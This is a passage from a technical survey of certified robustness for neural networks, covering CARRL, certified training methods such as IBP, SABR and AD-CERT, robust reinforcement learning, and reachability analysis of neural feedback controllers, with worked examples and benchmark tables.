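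The certificates don't explain all of these encouraging results. The guarantee requires ε to be at least as large as the actual error, but ε was much smaller in some of the successful runs. In one of Lütjens and colleagues' scenarios, noise moved each coordinate of the pedestrian's position by up to 0.4 m. The DQN collided, while CARRL got past the pedestrian with ε = 0.1, even though a ball of that size around the reading would contain the true position only about 6% of the time. In their cartpole test, noise of up to 0.25 on all four inputs lowered the score from 199 to 141. CARRL raised it to 180 with ε = 0.05, although the ball contained the true state only about once in 600 steps. In those tests, CARRL was a useful rule of thumb for making the agent more careful.

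The attack was also designed for an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, which CARRL doesn't do. An attacker who knew about CARRL could instead look for observations that mislead it, for instance by making every route to the goal look dangerous. The certificate would still hold at each step if ε were large enough, but the measured rewards might be lower.

Everett and colleagues tested a danger that the certificate doesn't cover, in which the observations were exact but the other agent sometimes steered deliberately at the robot. Once a second, with a probability that set its level of hostility, the agent aimed for where the robot was about to be. Treating the other agent's position as uncertain made CARRL keep a larger distance and reduced collisions, though reward improved less than it did with wrong observations.

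### Run times and the effect of tighter bounds

CARRL is fast enough for a control loop if the network is small. On one desktop processor, computing the bounds took 0.68 milliseconds per step for cartpole, compared with 0.24 milliseconds for the DQN alone. For collision avoidance, the times were 1.85 and 0.30 milliseconds. The 2019 version took about 20 milliseconds because it processed the 11 actions one after another.

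Everett and colleagues expect computation time to grow in proportion to the size of the network. This seems optimistic, because doubling the width of every layer gives about four times as many weights, but Fast-Lin then needs about eight times as many multiplications.

They also reran the collision avoidance task with the full linear program in place of Fast-Lin to test whether tighter bounds would lead to better decisions. For ε below 0.1, both versions took the same action on more than 99% of the steps, and the rewards were very similar. The choices diverged for larger ε. Fast-Lin's looser bounds added some caution, which helped slightly when ε was set too small for the attack and hurt slightly when it was too large.

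So there is little reason to use the linear program instead of Fast-Lin at small ε. Their agreement doesn't show that the actions were robust-optimal, though, because both methods can make the same mistake. In the example, both give y ≤ 3, so both pick a2 when the exact rule picks a1. They also have to agree more often at small ε because both approach the DQN's choice as ε goes to 0.

Partitioning can give tighter bounds than the linear program, as the four cells did in the example. Everett, Habibi and How tested partitioning on a navigation task with a network of the same size. Each coordinate of the other agent's position could be off by 0.5 m, which is well into the range where Fast-Lin's bounds are loose. With CARRL's usual bounds, the robot took a wide detour and needed 9 seconds to reach its goal. With CROWN and the greedy partitioning algorithm, it needed 7 seconds, or 22% less, and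 still avoided the other agent.

The robot arrived sooner because partitioning raised the lower bounds while keeping them valid, not because the robot gave up any worst-case protection with respect to the Q-network. But this is a single illustrated run, so it doesn't show how often partitioning changes the outcome or how many collisions there would be over hundreds of runs.

### Pong

Everett and colleagues also applied the decision rule to Pong, an Atari game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The DQN takes four greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers. An attacker moved the ball down by up to seven pixels in the images, so the DQN held its paddle too low and missed.

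The type of attack was known in advance. The agent moved the ball back up by each whole number of pixels from 0 to ε, ran the network on each version, and took the action with the highest minimum Q-value across these versions. Over 50 games per setting, the score generally rose until ε roughly matched the size of the attack, then fell as the agent became too cautious.

This calculation is exact and takes at most a handful of network runs, so the Pong experiment doesn't test the relaxation. It does support the decision rule, since choosing by the worst case also helped a convolutional network that works from images. Everett and colleagues conclude that their framework can be used for tasks with high-dimensional inputs, which is true when the error has few possible values. Enumeration was possible mainly because the attacker had so few moves, and less because pixels take whole-number values,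 which is the reason they give. If every pixel could change independently by one brightness level, there would be 3²⁸²²⁴ images to check, and CARRL would have to rely on its bounds again.

### Too much caution

In the pedestrian simulation, an agent with ε = 2 m turned away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Better bounds remove only one of several causes of such behaviour.

Loose bounds contribute to CARRL's pessimism. For one large ball, Everett and colleagues exhaustively sampled an action's Q-values and found a minimum of 0.3, while the computed bound was 0.16. They attribute the gap to Fast-Lin's lower lines. Still, in the two situations they checked, CARRL was less pessimistic than enlarging the obstacle to cover all its possible positions, which gave a Q-value below CARRL's bound for each action shown.

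Lütjens and colleagues suspect that the network is also unreliable over a large ball because the ball contains states that rarely occurred in training, where the Q-values are poor estimates. If those estimates happen to be low, the minimum over the ball tends to occur at these states. The agent encounters even more of them once it leaves its usual routes.

The remaining cause would persist even with a perfect network and exact bounds. If every way forward could lead to a collision in some possible state, a worst-case rule chooses to stay out of the way, however unlikely that state is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The example with Q(a2) = 0.5 shows a mild form of it. The exact rule chooses a2 because a1 could be worth 0, but a1 is worse than a2 on only 14% of the square, and its average Q-value is 1.33 if all points are equally likely. Choosing a2 is sensible against an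 attacker, but under ordinary noise it gives up more than half of the expected reward to avoid a possible loss of 0.5.

How much caution is worthwhile thus depends on the source of the error. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) found that too much caution can hurt even when only the worst case matters. It certifies lower bounds on the expected utility of an agent's total reward. Training the agent to be more risk-averse raised these bounds at first, then lowered them as its behaviour became too conservative.

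Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, also object that maximising the minimum can be extremely conservative. They propose minimising regret instead, which they define as the value a policy achieves without an attacker minus the value it achieves with one. Minimising regret alone can be just as cautious. If the Q-values in the last example are one-step rewards, a wrong observation can reduce the reward of a1 by 2 but cannot reduce that of a2, so minimising regret selects a2. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their methods therefore weighs value against regret. If regret has a weight of one half, a1 scores 2 − 1 = 1 and a2 scores 0.5, so the agent takes a1. Their methods do not provide a certificate.

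### Bounds on Q-values are not bounds on reward

CARRL's certificate compares the network's own estimates of two actions' values. Everett and colleagues assume that training makes these estimates equal to the true optimal Q-values, though they acknowledge that this won't hold exactly in practice. If every estimate were within α of the true value, one could lower Ql by α and raise Qu by α. The certificate would grow by 2α, and the agent's choice would stay the same because the shift is the same for every action. But nobody knows how to guarantee a particular α for a deep network, especially for states that were rare in training.

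The optimal Q-value is the reward an agent can expect if it takes one action now and acts optimally from then on, which assumes that it will observe later states correctly. But if its sensor is wrong now, it will probably be wrong at the next step too. Even with perfect Q-values, the agent may therefore receive less reward than a lower bound on the Q-value.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states in which an attacker can show the agent the wrong state. The policy that is optimal with correct observations then earns no reward, while one that acts at random still earns some. The paper also proves that under such an attacker there may be no policy that is best in every state, as there always is in an ordinary decision problem of this kind, because doing better in one state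 can mean doing worse in another.

Small losses also add up. If the Q-values are exact, the total expected loss over a run is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, discounted in the same way as the rewards. Without discounting, a shortfall of 0.02 at each of 50 steps adds up to 1, the entire reward for reaching the goal in the pedestrian task.

How often an attack changes an agent's action is also a poor guide to reward, because one bad action at the wrong time can matter more than several harmless ones. Belaire and colleagues attacked agents at a few moments in each run of a driving simulation where undisturbed agents scored about 22 points. An agent using an earlier defence changed its action in only 5% of these attacks but ended with 4.2 points, while one of their own agents changed its action in 60% of them and still scored 20.1.

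A certified bound on a Q-value doesn't establish that an action is safe, because a Q-value is an average over outcomes. In the pedestrian task, ignoring discounting, an action whose Q-value equals the bound of 0.16 might reach the goal 16% of the time and never collide. It might also reach the goal 33% of the time and collide the other 67%, since 0.33 − 0.25 · 0.67 is about 0.16. The certificate is the same in both cases. A heavier penalty for collisions would make low Q-values a better warning, but a claim such as "the robot stays at least half a metre away from the pedestrian" requires a certificate about positions over more than one step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi observe that earlier certificates in reinforcement learning treat each step separately and assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, while a real attacker can work out the agent's defence from its earlier actions and adjust.

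## Training networks that can be certified

The methods so far analyze a network that has already been trained. But how loose a bound is depends largely on the network's weights, and training can produce weights for which simple bounds are tight.

Neither ordinary training nor adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, makes a network easy to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images with ε = 2/255, or two brightness levels per pixel. It withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 73.3% of the test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. At ε = 8/255, a similar network withstood the attacks on 41.6% of the images, and the verifier certified none of the first 500.

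The example network shows how this can happen. Give x2 an adjustable weight w, so that the hidden neurons are

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

The original network has w = 1. For any w between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y = h1 + h2 over the square is 2, but the interval bound is 2 + 2w. An attack that finds the maximum always returns 2, so training against it does not favor smaller values of w, which give tighter bounds.

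### Using an upper bound as the loss

A classifier usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

log(1 + Σ exp(si − sc)),

where sc is the correct class's score and the sum runs over the scores si of the other classes. Robust training aims to minimise the largest value this loss takes anywhere in the ε-ball. Computing that value exactly is as hard as verifying the network. An attack gives a lower bound on it, because the attack finds one bad input but perhaps not the worst. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. It computes a proven lower limit mi on the correct class's lead over each other class, and minimises log(1 + Σ exp(−mi)).

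Suppose the correct class always scores 2.5 and the only other class scores y. With w = 1, the loss over the square depends on the method as follows:

| Method | Highest y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that is stuck at (0, 0) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Attack that finds the maximum | 2 | 0.47 |
| Fast-Lin | 3 | 0.97 |
| Intervals | 4 | 1.70 |

Training on the interval loss lowers w. Once w is below 0.25, the interval bound on y is below 2.5 and the network is certified on the whole square. At w = 0 the bound is exact, but the network has become 2·ReLU(x1) and ignores x2. Its output at (0, 1) is now 0, where the original output was 1. If the classes differ in x2, the network's clean accuracy, the share of undisturbed inputs it classifies correctly, will fall.

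Networks certified with interval bounds can, in principle, avoid such a loss. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a network by training, or establish how large it must be.

Interval training is unstable if it starts with the full ε. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced it, therefore raised ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. Shi and colleagues later shortened this schedule with better initialization and an extra penalty term.

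CROWN-IBP training starts with CROWN-IBP bounds, which are tighter than interval bounds and take one additional backward pass to compute. It then gradually shifts to pure interval bounds. In the example, the upper bound on y would start at 3 and move towards 4.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Finishing with the looser bound fits what researchers had repeatedly found, that interval training gave higher certified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five relaxations, using each both to train a network and to certify it afterwards. The tightness score in the table measures how much each relaxation can certify on the same ordinarily trained MNIST network, and a higher score means a tighter relaxation. The last two columns give certified accuracy.

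| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Sensitivity | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

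Training with intervals gave the best certification results in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture in the study's main comparison. The exception was a small network on clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% of images and intervals certified 40.4%.

This pattern would not appear if training always found the best weights. Symbolic intervals are provably tighter than plain ones, so they certify at least as many inputs for any fixed weights, including the weights that are best for plain intervals. Gradient descent fails to find the best weights for symbolic intervals, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons.

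One problem is that some relaxations give bounds that jump as the network's parameters change. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1. If b is slightly negative, CROWN chooses a lower line with slope 0, and the neuron's lower bound is 0. If b is slightly positive, CROWN chooses slope 1 and the bound drops to almost −1, although the true minimum is still close to 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect this drop. Symbolic intervals have a similar jump when a neuron changes from undecided to active, but plain intervals and Fast-Lin have none.

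The other reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a step δ in a fixed direction and write the output bound as a function of δ. For intervals, this function is piecewise linear. Fast-Lin's slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two functions of the weights, and each further layer multiplies and adds such ratios. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

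The table fits this explanation, but five relaxations can't separate the effects of three properties. In a further experiment that comes closer to isolating discontinuity, the researchers deliberately loosened interval bounds by adding up to 2 to each side before every ReLU, in a sawtooth pattern, and varied the number of jumps. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 78.3% with one jump per unit, 68.0% with 100, 24.9% with 300 and 11.3% with 1,000, which is what a network gets by answering "1" to every image. More jumps also make the bound steeper between them, so the test doesn't completely isolate discontinuity. A continuous version that always added the full 2 reached 73.4%, so a few jumps did less harm than the extra looseness.

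The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, for example by keeping CROWN's lower slope fixed. These changes tended to make another property worse, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead changes the loss, averaging it over small random changes to the weights. This turns each jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Mao and colleagues suggest developing training methods for relaxations that treat several neurons jointly. Such methods would probably have to overcome the same difficulty with optimisation.

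### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since the interval loss is too high and the attack loss too low, most recent methods aim for something in between.

SABR runs an attack, places a small box around the point it finds, and computes interval bounds for that box only. In the example, suppose the attack finds (1, 0) and the box is a quarter as wide as the square. The box's centre moves to (0.75, 0) to keep the box inside the square, so x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25. The interval bound on y is then 2.5 and the loss is 0.69.

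MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average,

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss).

With α = 0.1, the example's loss is 0.1 · 1.70 + 0.9 · 0.47, or about 0.60. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the correct class's leads with the same weights before computing the loss. That lead is 0.5 under the attack and −1.5 under the interval bound, so the weighted average is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55.

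None of these numbers is a valid bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's small box, for example, may not contain the worst input. The final certificate is still valid because, after training, a sound verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the network over the whole ε-ball, and its proof doesn't depend on how the weights were found.

The latest methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture already trained on attacked images. De Palma's CC-Dist starts from the CC-IBP loss and adds a penalty that keeps the new network's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with the difference between the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image and the new network's on the attacked one.

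The teacher's probabilities give the new network a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

Training on attacked images is essential. Melis and colleagues trained a network to match a robust teacher on clean images only, with no interval loss, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was 0.5%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher.

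### The best results and what they cost

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) retuned the older methods by automatically searching over their settings, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. The table compares some of its results with those of the newer methods. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
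|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59% | 64.43% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |
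| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 43.86% | 27.61% | De Palma |

The AD-CERT networks are much less accurate on clean images than their teachers, scoring 9.5 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points lower at 8/255, and 6.7 points lower on TinyImageNet. The gap to ordinary networks would be larger still, because the teachers were trained on attacked images, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

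Better verifiers could add little to these figures. At 2/255, the AD-CERT network withstood AutoAttack on 68.4% of the images, and the verifier certified 65.1%. That leaves only 3.3% in doubt, and at 8/255 less than 1%. Certified training has nearly closed the gap between attacks and proofs on these networks, so they misclassify most of the uncertified images, either under attack or without one.

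At a radius of 8/255, ReLU networks have hardly improved since interval training was introduced. Retuned interval training is within half a point of AD-CERT. SortNet does better with a different architecture, in which no score changes by more than ε if every pixel changes by at most ε. If the top score leads every other score by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore proven robust without any relaxation. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. He also notes that extra generated images help networks of SortNet's type, so SortNet's 40.39% may not be the best result now possible.

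Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better, because tuning can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an earlier benchmark study reported 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP. With better settings, Kaulen and colleagues raised these to 76.3% and 60.9%. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy was 59.8%, well below the 64.4% average De Palma reported.

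All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images that they report. Kaulen and colleagues did so too, to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, the trade-offs were worse on both CIFAR-10 benchmarks. They also argue for spending less time on verification. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, without changing which settings were best.

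### Robust training for agents

A Q-network learns from targets that depend on its own estimates, in states its own actions lead to. A robustness loss that distorts the Q-values can therefore distort the data the agent learns from.

In 2019, Fischer and colleagues trained two networks. An ordinary Q-network learns the values, while a "student" network learns to imitate its choices and acts in the game. Only the student's loss includes a robustness term, which can use either attacks or proven bounds on the student's outputs over the ε-ball around each observation. If the bounds are tight enough after training, they prove that no allowed error changes the student's action at a given observation, but not that the action is a good one.

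Zhang, Chen and colleagues described the problem in 2020 as a state-adversarial decision process. At each step an attacker replaces the true state s with any observation from an allowed set around it, such as an ε-ball. The agent chooses its action from the false observation, but the reward and the next state depend on s. For a Q-network, their method adds a penalty to the usual loss,

max(−c, max [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*)]),

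where a* is the best action at s, and the inner maximum covers all other actions a and all allowed observations s′. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c at every such observation.

In the two-action example, Q(a1) is 2 − y and Q(a2) is −0.6. The best action at the true state (0, 0) is a1. With the adjustable weight w, Fast-Lin shows that Q(a2) − Q(a1) is at most w − 0.6 over the square. At w = 1 this bound is 0.4, so it can't rule out that an attacker could make the agent switch to a2. If c is 0.1, the penalty lowers w to 0.5. The bound is then −0.1, which proves that the agent takes a1 everywhere in the square.

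For agents that output a continuous action or a set of action probabilities, the penalty measures how far the output can move as the input varies within the ball. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes two ways to estimate this maximum. A convex relaxation gives an upper bound and can later be used to certify individual actions. A randomised gradient search looks for the worst input, as an attack would, and gives no guarantee.

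A stable policy also limits the total damage in principle. If the attacker can change the agent's action with probability at most p at each step, the chance that the run has diverged from the attack-free one grows by at most p per step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss in discounted return is at most 20,000·p. But no attack can reduce the return by more than 200, so the bound is useful only if p is below 1%.

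Sometimes the best action really does change within the ball, for example when a pedestrian may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The penalty then pushes the network towards one action throughout the ball, even if its original Q-values were correct.

RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces this problem. It computes interval bounds on each action's Q-value and penalises overlap between the ranges, but mainly for actions whose values at the true state are far apart. A possible switch between two equally good actions therefore adds little penalty. In the original example, the interval range for Q(a1) is −2 to 2, which contains a2's value of −0.6. The two actions' values differ by 2.6 at (0, 0), so this overlap is penalised strongly. As with the previous method, the bounds can certify individual actions after training.

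WocaR-RL, from Liang and colleagues (2022), accounts for later steps in the loss. It uses a relaxation to find the actions an attacker might be able to cause, and trains a second network to estimate the total reward if the agent takes the worst of these actions at every step. The agent learns to raise both this estimate and the ordinary one. In the example with w = 1, Fast-Lin can't rule out a2, so the worst-case value at (0, 0) is −0.6. With w = 0.5, it rules out a2 and the value rises to 2. The relaxation's list of possible actions is sound, but the reward estimate comes from a trained network, so it isn't a certificate.

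An agent's score under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case reward, because a stronger attack might lower it further. Against a fixed agent, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, where its actions are the observations it shows the agent and its reward is the agent's loss. Researchers later trained attackers this way and lowered the rewards of agents that had withstood simpler attacks.

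Robustness over an ε-ball also doesn't cover larger changes to the surroundings. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested agents in Overcooked, a cooking game, after putting an extra onion or dish on a counter before the start. The agent still saw the kitchen accurately, but such small rearrangements sharply reduced the rewards of ordinary agents. Wang and Liu argue that the state-adversarial method, RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL are hard to apply here because they assume a different kind of attack. Their own method first teaches the agent by imitation to act in the changed kitchen roughly as it did in the original one, because an agent that earns no reward after the change would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

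## Certificates for a whole run of a controller

CARRL and most robust training methods handle one observation at a time. But proving that every action is nearly right doesn't prove that the run ends well, because each action changes the next state and small errors add up. Suppose a controller changes a cart's velocity by 0.1 too much at every step. After ten steps, the velocity is off by 1 and the position by 4.5. A good controller would correct the drift, but a per-step certificate can't account for the correction because it doesn't track where the cart is.

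Researchers have tried to certify whole runs in two ways. Reachability analysis encloses all the states the system could be in after each step and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Reward certificates give a lower bound on the total reward of a run.

### Carrying a set of states forward

Reachability analysis needs a model of the dynamics. The simplest is linear, with the next state equal to Ax + Bu + c, where x is the state, u is the controller's action, and A, B and c are known. The analysis starts from a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, no run that starts in the first set can enter it at any of those steps.

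The first hidden neuron of the example network can serve as a brake for a cart with position x1 and velocity x2:

- next x1 = x1 + x2
- next x2 = x2 − h1, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

The cart starts somewhere in the usual square, so its position after one step lies between −2 and 2. Its new velocity is the smaller of x2 and −x1, which lies between −1 and 1.

A crude analysis bounds the controller first and then the cart. Since h1 lies between 0 and 2, this gives a new velocity between −3 and 1. The velocity cannot reach −3, however, because that would require full braking at x2 = −1, and the controller brakes fully only at x1 = x2 = 1.

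Reach-LP, the method from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoids this by keeping the braking tied to the state. It uses CROWN to bound the action above and below by linear functions of the observation, then inserts these into the equations of motion. In the example, the upper line h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 gives

next x2 ≥ x2/2 − x1/2 − 1 ≥ −2,

and h1 ≥ 0 gives next x2 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. The remaining problem is always to find the extreme value of a linear function over a set. The dual-norm formula solves it for a ball, and a linear program solves it for other sets with flat sides.

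If sensor noise can shift each reading by up to 0.1, the neuron receives x1 + x2 + n, with n between −0.2 and 0.2, while the cart still moves according to its true state. The computed velocity range grows from [−2, 1] to [−2.2, 1]. Each later step has new noise, which the analysis must also include. Reach-LP can also include disturbances to the motion itself, such as wind, if their limits are known.

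### How boxes inflate the set

The table continues the example to the second step, without noise. In every row except the last, the analysis encloses the states in a box after the first step. The four cells are the quarters of the starting square.

| Analysis | Velocity after step 1 | Position after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and cart bounded separately | −3 to 1 | −5 to 3 |
| Reach-LP | −2 to 1 | −4 to 3 |
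| Reach-LP, four cells | −1.5 to 1 | −3 to 2 |
| Exact first step, then a box | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 |
| Exact | −1 to 1 | −3 to 1 |

Suppose there is a wall at position 2.5. The cart never gets past 2, but Reach-LP without partitioning can't prove that it misses the wall. Even a perfect analysis of the network can't prove it if the resulting states are then enclosed in a box. After one step, a cart at position 2 always has velocity −1, and a cart with velocity 1 is always at position 0. The box also contains a cart at position 2 with velocity 1, which would be at position 3 one step later. Over a longer run, these impossible states lead to further impossible states, and each new box encloses them all.

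One remedy is to use a shape with more sides. If Reach-LP also bounds x1 + x2 after the first step, using the lower line h1 ≥ x1 + x2, it finds that this sum is at most the starting value of x2, and hence at most 1. This sum is also the position after the second step, so the bound is exact. But someone has to choose the right direction in advance, and each extra side requires another optimisation at every step.

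The other remedy is partitioning, in which the program follows each cell through both steps separately and combines the results at the end. In the example, four cells lower the limit on the position from 3 to 2, which proves that the cart misses the wall. Smaller cells tighten both the lines around the neuron and the boxes.

### Reach-SDP and Reach-LP compared

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) had earlier used a semidefinite program for the same problem in *Reach-SDP*. They described the activation functions with quadratic constraints and optimised over the network and the dynamics together. They tested the method on a quadrotor, with a network that imitated a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead before each action.

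*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* compares the two methods on a system with a position and a velocity, like the cart. The partitioned versions divide the starting set into 16 cells.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, controller and dynamics separate | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Intervals with simulation-guided cells, separate | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
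| Reach-LP, partitioned | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.6 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 670 s | 12 |

Without partitioning, Reach-SDP has about an eighth of Reach-LP's error but takes 2,500 times as long. Partitioning reduces Reach-LP's error to a sixth of Reach-SDP's, and Reach-LP is still 160 times as fast. However, none of these sets is tight. If the error is the extra area divided by the true area, as in related papers by the same group, even an error of 12 means the computed set has 13 times the area of the true one.

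Real controllers also have limits, such as a maximum acceleration. Reach-LP handles these by adding two ReLUs to the network. Clipping u to the range from a to b is the same as computing

b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(u − a)).

The verifier then has to relax these two neurons as well. For dynamics with polynomial terms, Reach-LP bounds those terms with a semidefinite relaxation.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

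Forward analysis has to start again whenever the starting set changes. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and needs to be done only once. It computes a set containing every state from which the controller would enter the unsafe set within a given number of steps, so a robot outside the computed set is safe for that many steps. If the target is a goal instead of an obstacle, the computed set must contain only states that are sure to reach the goal, even if it misses some of them.

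A program can't simply run a network in reverse, because a ReLU output of 0 could come from any negative input. Backward methods therefore first ignore the controller and find all the states from which some permitted action could lead to the target. This set can be too large, so they then bound the network's output over it and keep only the states from which some action within those bounds leads to the target.

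Suppose that any position of 1.5 or more after the second step is unsafe for the cart. Without braking, the cart would reach an unsafe position from any start with x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 1.5. All such starts in the starting square lie in the box with x1 from −0.5 to 1 and x2 from 0.25 to 1. Over this box, x1 + x2 lies between −0.25 and 2, so CROWN uses the lower line h1 ≥ x1 + x2. With at least this much braking, the position after the second step is at most x2, and therefore at most 1, so no start in the square leads to an unsafe position.

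In backward analysis, errors compound over several steps, as they do in forward analysis. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) compares a basic method, BReach-LP, with a refined one, ReBReach-LP, which adds constraints linking several steps and divides the sets further. The refinement reduced the error at the final step from 21.96 to 2.74 and increased the running time from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds.

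HyBReach-LP, from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), divides the set of possible previous states at each step and runs CROWN on every piece. Rober, Everett and colleagues found in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) that the error stops falling after a certain number of pieces. To compute the set two steps before the target, HyBReach-LP also needs bounds on the action one step before the target. These bounds must hold over the entire set one step before the target, so they stay loose however finely HyBReach-LP divides the earlier set. Replacing the boxes with rotated rectangles didn't remove this limit.

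Rober and colleagues' solution is to divide the unsafe set too. Each piece then has its own, smaller sets at every earlier step, which tightens all the network bounds. They tested this over five steps on a controller with two layers of five neurons. One run left the unsafe set whole and divided the previous states into 144 pieces. Another divided the unsafe set into 16 pieces and, for each of those, divided the previous states into nine. By their formula, both runs solve 2,880 linear programs, but only the second brought the error close to zero.

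These backward analyses assume that the controller observes the state exactly. If the sensor is noisy, the program must include the noise in the network bounds, and the robot must check that the whole ε-ball around its reading lies outside the dangerous set.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

Closed-loop verification has its own annual competition, which compares tools without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools and 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the same benchmarks with four of those tools. Most of the systems have continuous, nonlinear dynamics, while the network updates its action at fixed intervals. In the selected results below, a time means the tool proved the property, and a dash means it reported no result.

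| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | undecided |
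| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | – | – | undecided |

The navigation task shows how much training can affect verification. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but one was trained on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA proved the property about 180 times as fast for the set-trained controller as for the other, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 cells instead of 640.

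Partitioning also allowed CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting set into 1,024 cells, to prove the quadrotor property. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set with sides 1% as long.

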